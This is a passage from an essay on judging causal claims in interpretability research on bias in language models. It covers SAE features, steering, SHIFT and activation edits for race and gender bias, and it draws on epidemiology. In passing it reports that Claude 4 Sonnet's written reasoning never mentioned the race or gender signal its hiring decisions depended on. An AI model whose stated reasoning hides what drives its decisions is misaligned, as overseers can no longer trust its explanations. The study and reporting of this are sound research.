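The argument about steering is sound, and it applies to F. If forcing F up made approvals fall, the result would fit either of the first two rows in the table about sorting. But the evidence does not establish that bias and knowledge can never be separated. *Case Study* relies on a qualitative summary of earlier work, much of which removed whole directions or subspaces for gender. An edit designed to remove all information about gender is likely to remove the useful part too.

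Shan and Mueller's results come close to a double dissociation for race. Removing one set of features cut race bias by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2 points. Removing a different set, those that correlated with race in the profession task, lowered accuracy on names from 94.9% to 81.1% and raised the bias by 11.1%. These results would be hard to explain if the model used exactly the same components for both tasks, but they allow for partial overlap. *GKnow* found that removing gender neurons from Olmo had side effects that suggest overlap for gender.

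However, recognizing names is only one kind of demographic knowledge. Most American nurses are women, and a model whose answers match this scores as biased when the reference is equal shares. The education task used actual statistics as the reference, so the same kind of knowledge lowers the bias score there. Gemma had to pick a gender for "nurse", so "Female" might reflect a stereotype or a fact about the workforce. Shan and Mueller therefore separated recognition of names from associations with professions. Whether those associations are bias depends on what someone uses them for, so no measurement of the feature can settle the question.

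The loan example is easier in this respect, because the bank has decided that the applicant's name should not count. Any part of the gap that passes through F is unwanted, whether F encodes a stereotype or a true average.

### Gender in professional biographies

The best-known demonstration that SAE features can be used to remove an unwanted concept, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), has a similar problem with labels. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender alone, and it largely did. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, its answers matched the person's gender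 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time.

The researchers' method, SHIFT, needs no balanced data. They estimated which SAE features contributed most to the classifier's accuracy and found 67. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most and checked which words it made more likely. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as one that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They set these 55 to zero and kept the others, such as one for "RN" and "nurse".

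| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The "worst group" is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession that the classifier handled worst. A classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. Removing 55 neurons worked much less well (75.5% on profession), even though the researchers used the balanced data to help choose them.

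Many of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed simply detected gendered pronouns or names, according to their own diagram, which suggests that they removed something narrower than the model's concept of gender. A later re-examination split the features into 10 from the embedding, where the model has turned each token into numbers but has not yet combined it with its neighbours, and 45 from deeper in the model.

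| Features removed | Matches profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 at the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The 45 deeper ones | 84% | 58.5% |

The ten did better than the 45, especially for the worst group. A feature at the embedding can respond only to the current token, so removing one that detects "she" is much like deleting "she" from the biography. The re-examination also removed pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts and trained a new classifier on an early layer, without any SAE. That classifier reached 93.7% on the balanced set and 89.2% in the worst group.

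Removing only the 45 deeper features still had a large effect. Removing each group separately raised accuracy by about 24 and 22 points, which together is far more than the 27 points gained by removing both. This would be expected if the deeper features mostly pass on what the token detectors pick up, because removing either group would then have a similar effect.

SHIFT removed the classifier's reliance on gender, and the people who inspected the features chose well. But this dataset can't show that they removed a concept of gender, because most of the gender signal came from words like "she" and "Mr". A concept of gender would also connect those words to less direct clues, such as a women's college or a career in men's football. Testing for it would require biographies that contain only such clues. If removing the same features made no difference on those biographies, "detector of gendered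 words" would be a better label for them than "gender".

In the loan example, F might similarly be a detector for the 40 names in the test. Removing F would then do no more than blanking out the names, which the bank could do in the prompt. It would also fail on names that the detector doesn't recognize.

### What "removing gender" means

Miguel Hernán objects to treating obesity as a cause because losing weight through diet and losing it through liposuction are different interventions. The same objection applies to labels like "gender". His 2016 paper "Does water kill?" makes the general point. Water can save a thirsty person, drown a swimmer or carry cholera, so the question has no answer until someone specifies what people would do with the water and what they would do otherwise.

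The condition at issue, consistency, requires that a person who has a body mass index of 20 would have had the same outcome if someone had assigned them to 20. In a passage that Vandenbroucke and colleagues quote, Hernán and Taubman object that this imagined assignment is too vague, because nobody knows how each person in an observational study reached 20. The result, a body mass index of 20, may also be vague. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, which defends Hernán's side, points out that people could lose weight from the waist or from the hips, apparently with different consequences for the heart.

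Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that this confuses a state with the means of bringing it about. In his notation, do(obesity = *x*) stands for an ideal, minimal change that sets obesity to *x* and lets everything else respond as usual. He compares obesity with the air pressure in a tyre, which nobody can change without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air. It still makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the ride.

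For features, Pearl and Hernán are each right about part of the claim. A researcher can perform Pearl's ideal change on a model, because "set F to 0.3 at layer 20" specifies the intervention exactly. Hernán's objection applies when the researcher describes the result as "removing the applicant's race". In the biographies, "removing gender" could mean deleting pronouns, silencing ten token detectors or erasing every clue to gender, including the women's college, and each would produce a different classifier.

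Researchers disagree about how exact a label has to be. In their *Authors' Reply* (2016), Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce object that the stricter camp has never made clear what an intervention is or what makes one well defined. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes an argument about weight-loss trials that offers a practical test without settling the general question. A trial can't assign people to lose weight, only to follow programmes that may also improve health in other ways. But if several programmes that work through different mechanisms bring similar benefits, the weight loss itself is probably the cause.

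The loan researcher can test her label the same way by comparing her edits to F with a change outside the model, such as replacing every name with initials. If both changes recover the same approvals for the same applicants, she has good grounds for saying that F carries the group signal from the name. Her label is too broad if patching F recovers approvals only for women in group B while using initials also recovers them for men.

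### A different dictionary gives different features

F's label also depends on the dictionary she found it in. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point can learn different features, and so can SAEs of different sizes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They then inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations had captured something that SAE lacked, while one that worsened it duplicated what the SAE already had. According to Lin and Liu's summary, about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one.

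Larger dictionaries also combine simpler features. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might contain six features, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square activates two. A large one might contain nine, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. SAE training penalizes having many features active at once, so it favours the nine. Leask and colleagues checked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the first one's directions. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

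A small dictionary might contain "woman" and "nurse" as separate features, and a large one "female nurse". The SAE could have created the combined feature simply because the two often appear together in text, so finding it does not establish that the model ties the job to the gender. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that when two features always occur together, no SAE trained only to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every group-B name in the SAE's training text came with signs of poverty, F could be a blend of the two, and its most typical texts would not reveal it.

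Lin and Liu conclude that researchers are not justified in attributing behaviour to individual features if no dictionary is the correct one. This holds for statements such as "the model has a feature for race, and it is F", but it is too strong for the effect of an edit, because patching along F's direction changes approvals by the same amount whichever dictionary suggested the direction. Leask and colleagues advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. The loan researcher could go further and repeat her analysis with each dictionary, patching all the features that respond to the applicant's group. If the total change in approvals stays about the same while the individual features differ, her result concerns the group signal and doesn't depend on how an SAE divides it.

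### Varying race or gender alone

Even if a feature were perfectly labelled as race, there would still be a dispute about whether race can be a cause. Some statisticians hold that there is "no causation without manipulation", and Pearl complains that this slogan has discouraged researchers from calling sex or race a cause. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains the reasoning behind the slogan: a counterfactual has to describe a condition that was possible for that individual at the time, and a different sex or race usually was not. Pearl instead counts a variable as a cause if other things respond to it, so he considers sex a cause because height and hormones respond to it. Vandenbroucke and colleagues add that epidemiology has long and successfully treated states such as being male as causes.

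Experiments on models avoid part of the problem because they change a text rather than a person. But researchers can choose among several texts, and the question they can answer depends on which one they use.

| What the researcher changes | What may change with it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A line stating the applicant's race | Nothing else in the text | Does the model treat the stated category differently? |
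| The name | Hints of class, religion or age | Does the model treat these names differently? |
| Everything that tends to go with race, including address and credit history | Real differences in risk | How do outcomes differ between the groups as they are? |
| F alone | Anything else that shares its direction | How much of the name's effect passes through F? |

Changing only the name holds income and credit score fixed. This tests whether a lender treats equally qualified people equally, but it leaves out any discrimination that lowered an applicant's credit score. Someone who thinks of race as a social position made up of such disadvantages may say that the matched pairs never varied race. Shan and Mueller cautiously describe their racial and gender categories as textual proxies.

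The differences between these changes also help test whether F is labelled correctly. Bowen and colleagues found gaps in mortgage recommendations both when the application stated the applicant's race and when only the name signalled it. If F represents race in general, it should rise in both situations, and setting it to its value in the matched copy should narrow both gaps. If F rises only for names, it is a name feature, and a bank that edits it would not change any bias caused by stating the applicant's race.

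## Whether the finding holds on other prompts, measures and models

The loan researcher has tested F with one prompt, one measure of bias and one model. The bank will want to rely on her finding for next year's applicants, after a change to the prompt, and perhaps after it replaces the model. Hill's viewpoint of consistency asks whether different investigators find the same association in different places and circumstances. (Hernán's condition about well-defined interventions has the same name but is a separate idea.)

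### Effects that depend on the prompt

A cause can have different effects on different people, which epidemiologists call effect modification. Penicillin, for example, cures many infections but can kill a patient who is allergic to it. If a trial enrolled nobody with the allergy, its results could be correct for its own patients but dangerous to apply to others.

Asiaee describes the score from a patching experiment as an average over a population of tests. For a model, that population is the set of prompts, so a different set can give a different score even though the model is the same. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* explains how this can happen. The effect of one component can depend on the states of others, which vary with the prompt.

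Suppose an edit to F narrows the loan model's gap from 8 points to 5, and the researcher then separates the applicants by type of employment.

| Applicants | Pairs | Gap before the edit | Gap after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 700 | 8 points | 2 points |
| Self-employed | 300 | 8 points | 12 points |
| All | 1,000 | 8 points | 5 points |

The 3-point improvement is a correct average, but it describes neither group. It also depends on the mix of applicants. At a branch where 30% are salaried and 70% self-employed, the gap after the edit would be

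0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 12 = 9 points

so the same edit would make the branch's decisions more unequal. Joshi and colleagues use the term transportability for the question of when a result carries over to a new setting. Here the researcher can answer it by reweighting the two groups, provided that employment is the only relevant difference between the branches.

### What an average can hide

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In one, an SAE feature seemed important for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, but its activations showed that the model used it only when the repeated name came first in the opening pair. In the other, increasing the strength of a steering vector for support of gun rights smoothly raised the average response but lowered a substantial share of the individual responses.

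Steering often shifts individual examples away from the intended answer. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first study to measure how steering effects vary between individual examples. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering raised the average preference for the intended answer with every type of training prompt, yet 29% to 43% of examples shifted the opposite way. A later study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that 3% to 50% of examples did so, depending on the dataset. Even in the six datasets where steering worked best, the share was 9.5% to 22.5%.

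The note on population statistics recommends reporting the variance of an effect along with its mean. The variance would alert readers to the problem, but it wouldn't show a bank which applicants the edit harms. The loan researcher should also report the gap for each important group of applicants, and count the pairs in which the edit removed a difference between the two decisions and those in which it created one. She should choose the groups in advance, because testing many groups produces false alarms, just as testing many features does.

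### Bias inside the model and bias in its outputs

A finding may also fail to carry over from one measure of bias to another. Researchers first studied this problem in word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that older systems used to represent words. A common measure of a word's gender bias was its position along the direction from "she" to "he", and two debiasing methods reduced this measure substantially. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) used an algorithm to sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters, before and after debiasing. The clusters' accuracy in matching the words' original gender associations fell only from 99.9% to 92.5% with one method and from 100% to 85.6% with the other. "Nurse", for example, was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". As with a probe, the clustering doesn't show that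 any application used the information.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias in embeddings correlates with bias in the applications that use them. They made embeddings more or less biased, trained systems on them, and measured the bias in the systems' errors. Some systems worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of trained systems, no correlation held in all conditions. The correlation was moderately positive for pronouns with one type of embedding, absent with another, and negative in some of the hate speech tests.

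Part of the mismatch came from measuring different biases. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) used the same words for both measures, the correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but remained low or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an internal measure that had correlated strongly with output bias no longer did so (*r*² = 0.025) when computed on a different dataset.

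Internal measures and output measures still disagree in current models. Fuentes and Mueller built an "expertise" direction from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their novice counterparts. They then put professional questions to three small open-weight models and varied how the user described themselves. Race, gender and socioeconomic status all shifted the models' position along this direction, but only socioeconomic status clearly affected the reading level of their answers. The answers may have differed in ways that reading level doesn't capture. Steering Gemma-2-2B toward expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it away lowered the rate to 24.8%, but the smaller shifts caused by race or gender may not change any hiring decision.

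Different output measures also give different results for the same model. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini several tasks involving the same groups and types of bias. On a stereotype score where about 0.5 is neutral, the model scored 1.00 when making decisions and 0.574 when completing sentences.

The evidence on repairs is more encouraging. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used one metric for both pretrained models and the tasks people prompt them to do, and found that bias can transfer from the model to the tasks. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested whether reducing bias in a pretrained model also reduces it in later tasks. They trained three models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In Llama-3.1, the difference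 between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then adapted the models to predict employment, income and credit risk. Unfairness was lower in 23 of 27 comparisons with models that had not received the earlier training.

Most of the improvements were much smaller than the change in the stereotypes. For income, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners was more than 30 points and fell by only 0.5 to 1.1. For credit risk, the corresponding gap in Llama rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points. Arzaghi and colleagues measured stereotypes from answer probabilities rather than activations, so their result is only indirect evidence about F. It suggests that reducing a model's stereotypes usually improves its decisions a little, and that the bank would still have to measure those decisions.

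### Different models, different gaps

A feature that lowers the chances of Black applicants in one model can't explain the decisions of a model that favours them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compared 14 models on the same pairs of candidates. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 points more often. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant gap or favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. The 3.01-point gap was in Llama-3.1-8B, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B had almost none.

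Gender gaps in hiring are more consistent. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found gaps in five of seven models, all in favour of women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models also favoured women with Japanese prompts and résumés, even when the prompt told the model to ignore the candidate's name and gender.

Similar outputs can have different causes. Gemma and Qwen both made fair mortgage decisions in Tripathy and Buckmann's tests but responded to steering in opposite patterns. A result for race also may not apply to gender, since Shan and Mueller's edits affected the two differently within a single model.

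### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks measured bias and tried to correct it in several settings. They asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, using real résumés with names that signalled race and gender. Every prompt told the model to avoid bias. With simple prompts, the racial gap was about 2 points or less in four open-weight models.

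Adding details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from Meta's careers page, raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the diversity-related language from Meta's text made little difference.

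The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the demographic signal, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Bowen and colleagues closed a gap in mortgage approvals with a short instruction, but these results suggest that such a fix may fail when the prompt is more realistic.

Karvonen and Marks next edited the activations of the four open-weight models. For race and gender separately, they calculated the difference between two groups' average activations on an unrelated set of invented scenarios. They divided each entry by its normal variation and rescaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction *u*. They then set every activation's position along *u* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups:

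*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*)*u*

In the loan example, this would set F to 0.7 for everyone. They applied the edit at every layer and token. Setting the position to zero instead had worked in early tests on two of the models but badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race on the résumé was membership of a college alumni network, such as that of Howard, a historically Black university, or Georgetown. The directions therefore represent more than a list of names. The edit's unwanted side effects varied between models.

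| Model | Score on a general knowledge test | Share of candidates accepted, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the less favoured group's acceptance would increase overall acceptance by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 6. Acceptance rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient in general. With simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance changed by at most 1.8 points in any model.

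This is among the strongest results so far for repairing bias, but it is weaker evidence about any one feature. The main experiments don't compare the edit with equally large edits in random directions, and because the edit is applied at every layer and token, it can't show where the model uses race.

### A repair that did not carry over

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a small Gemma model in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They applied distributed alignment search to college admissions decisions and found a 500-dimensional "race subspace", about a quarter of the activation's dimensions. Replacing each applicant's values in that subspace with the average across races cut a bias score from 13.5 to 5.8, on a scale from 0 (equal treatment) to 50.

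They then tried the admissions subspace in three new settings.

| New setting | Bias score before and after | Result of a control edit or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 → 2.7 | Removing a random subspace gave 4.0 |
| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | Acceptance fell from about 41% to 4% |
| Race stated in the profile | 22.3 → 4.8 | Averaging the whole activation gave 5.1 |

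Nguyen and Tan count only hiring as a success. Even in hiring, removing a random subspace produced 72% of the reduction, although the comparison is inexact because one edit averages values and the other deletes them. With the bulleted list, the score improved largely because the model rejected almost everyone.

The two studies differ in their models, prompts and edits, so they don't establish why one repair carried over better than the other. One possible reason is that training hundreds of dimensions to change particular decisions is more likely to overfit the original prompts than taking the difference between two averages.

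### What agreement across settings adds

If F's effect persists with new names, a new layout and another lending task, it is unlikely to be an accident of the original prompts. Hill gave more weight to similar results reached in different ways than to repetitions of the same study design. Agreement between patching, ablation and replacing the names with initials would therefore be stronger evidence for F's effect than another thousand pairs in the same format.

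Tests can agree because they all share the same error, as may have happened in the flu vaccine studies. If every edit to F also makes the model more lenient, the leniency alone may narrow the gap in every setting. The researcher therefore needs control edits in the new settings as well as the original one.

The original finding can still be true if it fails to hold elsewhere. For example, F may cause part of the gap among salaried applicants and none of it among the self-employed. The researcher should then limit her claim to salaried applicants and test any explanation of the difference on new applications.

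Karvonen and Marks calculated new directions for each of their four models, because a direction in one model's activations has no fixed meaning in another's. Their success across the four models suggests that the same procedure can find a useful direction in a fifth, which is a more general claim than the one about F. If the bank replaces its own model, the researcher will have to find a new F and repeat the tests on it.

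## How much evidence to require before acting on a diagnosis

The bank will have to decide what to do about F before the researcher has run every possible test. Hill ended his 1965 lecture with the same problem. He said that, on scientific grounds, people should judge evidence on its merits, regardless of what depends on the verdict. But the aim of occupational medicine is usually to act, and he thought it reasonable to ask for more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. He thought relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because a mistaken restriction would do little harm to patients or the industry. Fair evidence might justify replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel they disliked at home.

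Even then, he did not think anyone had to answer every critic before acting. All scientific work is incomplete, but he did not accept this as a reason to ignore existing knowledge or to postpone action that seems necessary in light of it.

### A threshold for acting

A little arithmetic makes Hill's idea precise. Let *p* be the probability that a diagnosis is right, *B* the net benefit of acting on it if it is right, and *C* the net harm of acting on it if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is better on average if

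*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that if F causes most of the loan model's gap, dealing with it would prevent 10 units of harm. Extra monitoring, in which staff review refusals where F is high, has a downside equal to 1 unit of harm whether or not the diagnosis is right. So *B* is 9, *C* is 1, and the threshold is 10%. Editing the deployed model has a downside of 6 units, because the edit might damage the model's judgment of risk and the bank might audit less carefully afterwards. So *B* is 4, *C* is 6, and the threshold is 60%.

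If the researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that F causes most of the gap, the bank should monitor but not edit. On average, monitoring gains 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 1 = 3 units, while editing loses 2.

It may also be worth running another test. At a probability of 40%, a conclusive test would be worth up to 1.6 units to the decision about editing, because there is a 40% chance that it would justify an edit worth 4. The test would be worth 2.4 units at 60%, but only 0.3 at 95%, since the bank would already edit and would rarely be wrong. Testing is therefore most valuable when the probability is close to the threshold. Real tests are sometimes wrong, so they are worth less than these figures.

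The bank can also lower the threshold by making errors less harmful. If staff checked the edited model's decisions and could switch the edit off, *C* might fall from 6 to 2. *B* might also fall, from 4 to 3, because checking takes staff time. The threshold would then be 40%.

These figures are invented, and real values of *B* and *C* would be hard to estimate. The bank bears the losses from a failed edit, but group-B applicants are harmed if it wrongly leaves the model alone, so a bank that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high.

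Some philosophers doubt that researchers can leave such judgments to the decision-maker. They argue that scientists inevitably consider how harmful each kind of error would be when they accept or reject a hypothesis. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarizes this argument, known as the argument from inductive risk. The loan researcher considers these harms when she decides that a change of less than one point counts as no effect. She can limit the influence of her own values by reporting her estimate and its uncertainty instead of only a verdict, so that the bank can apply its own threshold.

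### What has to be true for each action

The probability in the formula refers to a particular claim, and different actions depend on different claims.

| Action | What has to be true | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test F further | F might contribute to the gap | F differs between the two copies of new applications |
| Use F for monitoring | F picks out decisions worth reviewing | F predicts which refusals depend on the name, and continues to do so on later applications |
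| Edit F in the deployed model | The edit narrows the gap and does little damage | A trial on new, realistic applications, with control edits |
| Withdraw the model | Its decisions are unacceptable, and no quicker remedy is reliable | A gap in matched pairs under the prompts the bank really uses |
| Publicly accuse the developer of building a model that discriminates through a race feature | The gap is real, much of it passes through F, and F represents race | Matched pairs, patching at natural values, control edits, tests of the label, and replication by another team |

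Withdrawing the model is drastic, but it requires no knowledge of the bias feature. The nickel refinery that Hill described is a good precedent. The refinery changed its processes in 1923, before anyone had recognized a hazard. Men who started work there after that year had no nasal cancer and no excess of lung cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, yet Hill thought few people would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave industrial hazard.

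A public accusation needs the most evidence about F only if it mentions F. Matched pairs are enough to show that a model refuses more applicants with group-B names. Adding that the model does so through a race feature makes the accusation much harder to prove but the discrimination no worse, so an accuser can usually leave it out.

Joshi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between uses of a model's internal representations. A classifier needs only a representation in which a straight boundary separates the two classes, even if no single feature matches a concept. They suggest that steering requires the right group of directions, and that editing a piece of knowledge requires the right individual elements. For the bank, F could therefore be useful for monitoring even if it mixes group membership with unstable income, but deleting that mixture could make the model worse at predicting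 risk.

### When a treatment works on the wrong thing

An edit to F needs its own trial, whatever the researcher has concluded about the cause of the gap, because the probability that the edit will help is different from the probability that F causes the gap. An edit that makes the model more favourable to group B could cancel the gap even if a separate signal G causes all of it. And if F does cause the gap, deleting F may fail because a backup takes over, or may do more harm than good.

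Cardiologists learned this from a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, some patients have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors widely prescribed several drugs that suppressed the extra beats, believing this would prevent deaths. To test that belief, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

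The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

In CAST, the drugs suppressed the extra beats, which were a warning sign, as intended, and more patients died. The trial showed that doctors should not give these drugs to such patients, but it left open whether the extra beats cause sudden death. Suppressing them may have prevented some deaths while the drugs caused more in another way.

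Leefmann, drawing on a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman, describes how the drugs reached the market. The US drug regulator and the manufacturers held a conference on what approval trials should measure. The experts disagreed, but the participants settled on suppression of the extra beats, which was cheaper to study than deaths. The resulting trials could show that a drug suppressed extra beats, but not that it helped patients. Even Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the theory that extra beats bring on sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment.

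A lower value of F and a probe that can no longer detect the applicant's group are both equivalent to fewer extra beats. They show that the edit acted on its target, but the bank needs to know how it affected decisions. The main outcome of the bank's trial should be the gap in approvals on new applications, with an equally disruptive control edit in place of the placebo. The trial should also measure how well the model predicts risk and how it treats groups other than A and B. If staff make the final decision, the bank should check those decisions too, because the model's recommendation is only a proxy for whether an applicant gets the loan.

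The trial has to be large enough to detect uncommon harm. If an edit causes the model to wrongly refuse 5 in every 1,000 applicants, a test on 100 applications has a 61% chance of including no such refusals.

Doctors may also have read too much into CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that they applied its result to many heart conditions the trial had not covered. The trial enrolled only people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Likewise, a harmful edit to F in one loan model would be weak evidence against editing other models.

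### Agreement between different methods

Triangulation means testing a claim with several methods that have different weaknesses. If the methods agree, no single weakness is likely to explain all the results. Hill used a study of whether personal crises bring on stomach ulcers to show how a single method can mislead. Researchers ask patients admitted for an ulcer operation about recent troubles at home, and compare their answers with those of patients admitted for a hernia operation. Someone whose marriage has just collapsed can put off a hernia operation, but must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises do not cause ulcers, and repeating the study in the same way would not reveal the mistake.

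This objection did not apply to the evidence on smoking. By 1964, a US government committee had found the association between smoking and lung cancer in 29 studies that started with patients and looked back, and in 7 that followed people over time. An error in how researchers chose or questioned patients could affect the first kind of study, but it could hardly produce the same result in the second.

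The loan researcher can combine patching with a second test that replaces names with initials. Patching may create unnatural activations, and using initials removes every signal from the name, not just F. If the applicants who gain approval from the patch also gain it from the initials, neither weakness easily explains the overlap. She still needs a control edit to rule out the possibility that both changes make the model more lenient in general.

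The benefit of using two methods depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose the researcher starts with a 40% probability that feature F causes most of the gap. Each method supports this claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false.

| Results | Probability that F causes most of the gap |
|---|---|
| None yet | 40% |
| One method supports the claim | 73% |
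| Both support it, and their errors are independent | 91% |
| Both support it, but they always make the same errors | 73% |

In practice, the experiments will share some of their errors. Patching, ablation and steering may all use the same direction, and if that direction represents social class instead of race, all three will mislead her in the same way. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. A second direction, found by another team using different names and a different dictionary, would probably add more evidence than a fourth experiment on the first.

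### What a causal claim should disclose

The researcher's probability for F depends partly on assumptions that others may not share. Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to state such assumptions, as economists do when they make causal claims. A paper should say in its abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. It should then list the assumptions, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

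One assumption behind the patching result on F is that the patch does not activate a pathway that is dormant on real applications. Another is that the approval rate measures what the bank means by bias. If the first is false, the 2 points that the patch recovers may not normally pass through F. A bank that knows this can ask for the relevant test before it pays for an edit.

Lin and Liu's evidence that papers omit these assumptions comes mainly from their audit, in which one person coded ten hand-picked papers. Six papers discussed some assumptions informally, and four stated none. Five treated a good score on some measure as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three did so in part. Only two clearly distinguished them, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

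In the larger audit, the two coders read only the abstracts of the 30 papers and basic details such as the venue, so they could not establish that the main texts lacked a section on assumptions. The count of papers that substituted a score for an assumption rose from 19 under a strict rule to 26 under a permissive one. The coders agreed on how much a paper disclosed for only 57% of the papers. The audits support the modest conclusion that prominent papers don't routinely disclose their assumptions, but they don't measure how common the omission is across the field.

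One objection is that authors would soon fill the new section with standard phrases. Lin and Liu accept this risk and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from a checklist. A more serious limit is that the bank can't learn from a list how likely each assumption is to be true. The list also has to fit the claim. Lin and Liu include the assumption that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, which a researcher needs to say that F is the whole mechanism, but not to say that patching F recovered 2 points.

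Joshi and colleagues' proposal is easier for authors to follow, because it mostly affects their wording. They ask researchers to match each claim to the rung of Pearl's causal ladder that their evidence reaches. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a harmful request, the researcher may say that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activations changes refusals, she may say that this intervention works under the conditions she tested. She may not say that she has found the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the model.

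This would prevent many overstatements, although some of the mismatches they found in published papers may reflect convention. They treated verbs such as "encodes" as potentially strong causal claims, but many researchers use these verbs loosely. The rungs also classify evidence by kind, not amount. An ablation tested on 20 applications ranks above an association that has held across 20,000, but the association would be the better basis for monitoring.

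### Judging an edit by its results

Some researchers would worry less about causes and more about whether a method solves the problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses a practical goal and measures progress on a proxy task, a smaller task that researchers can test on current models.

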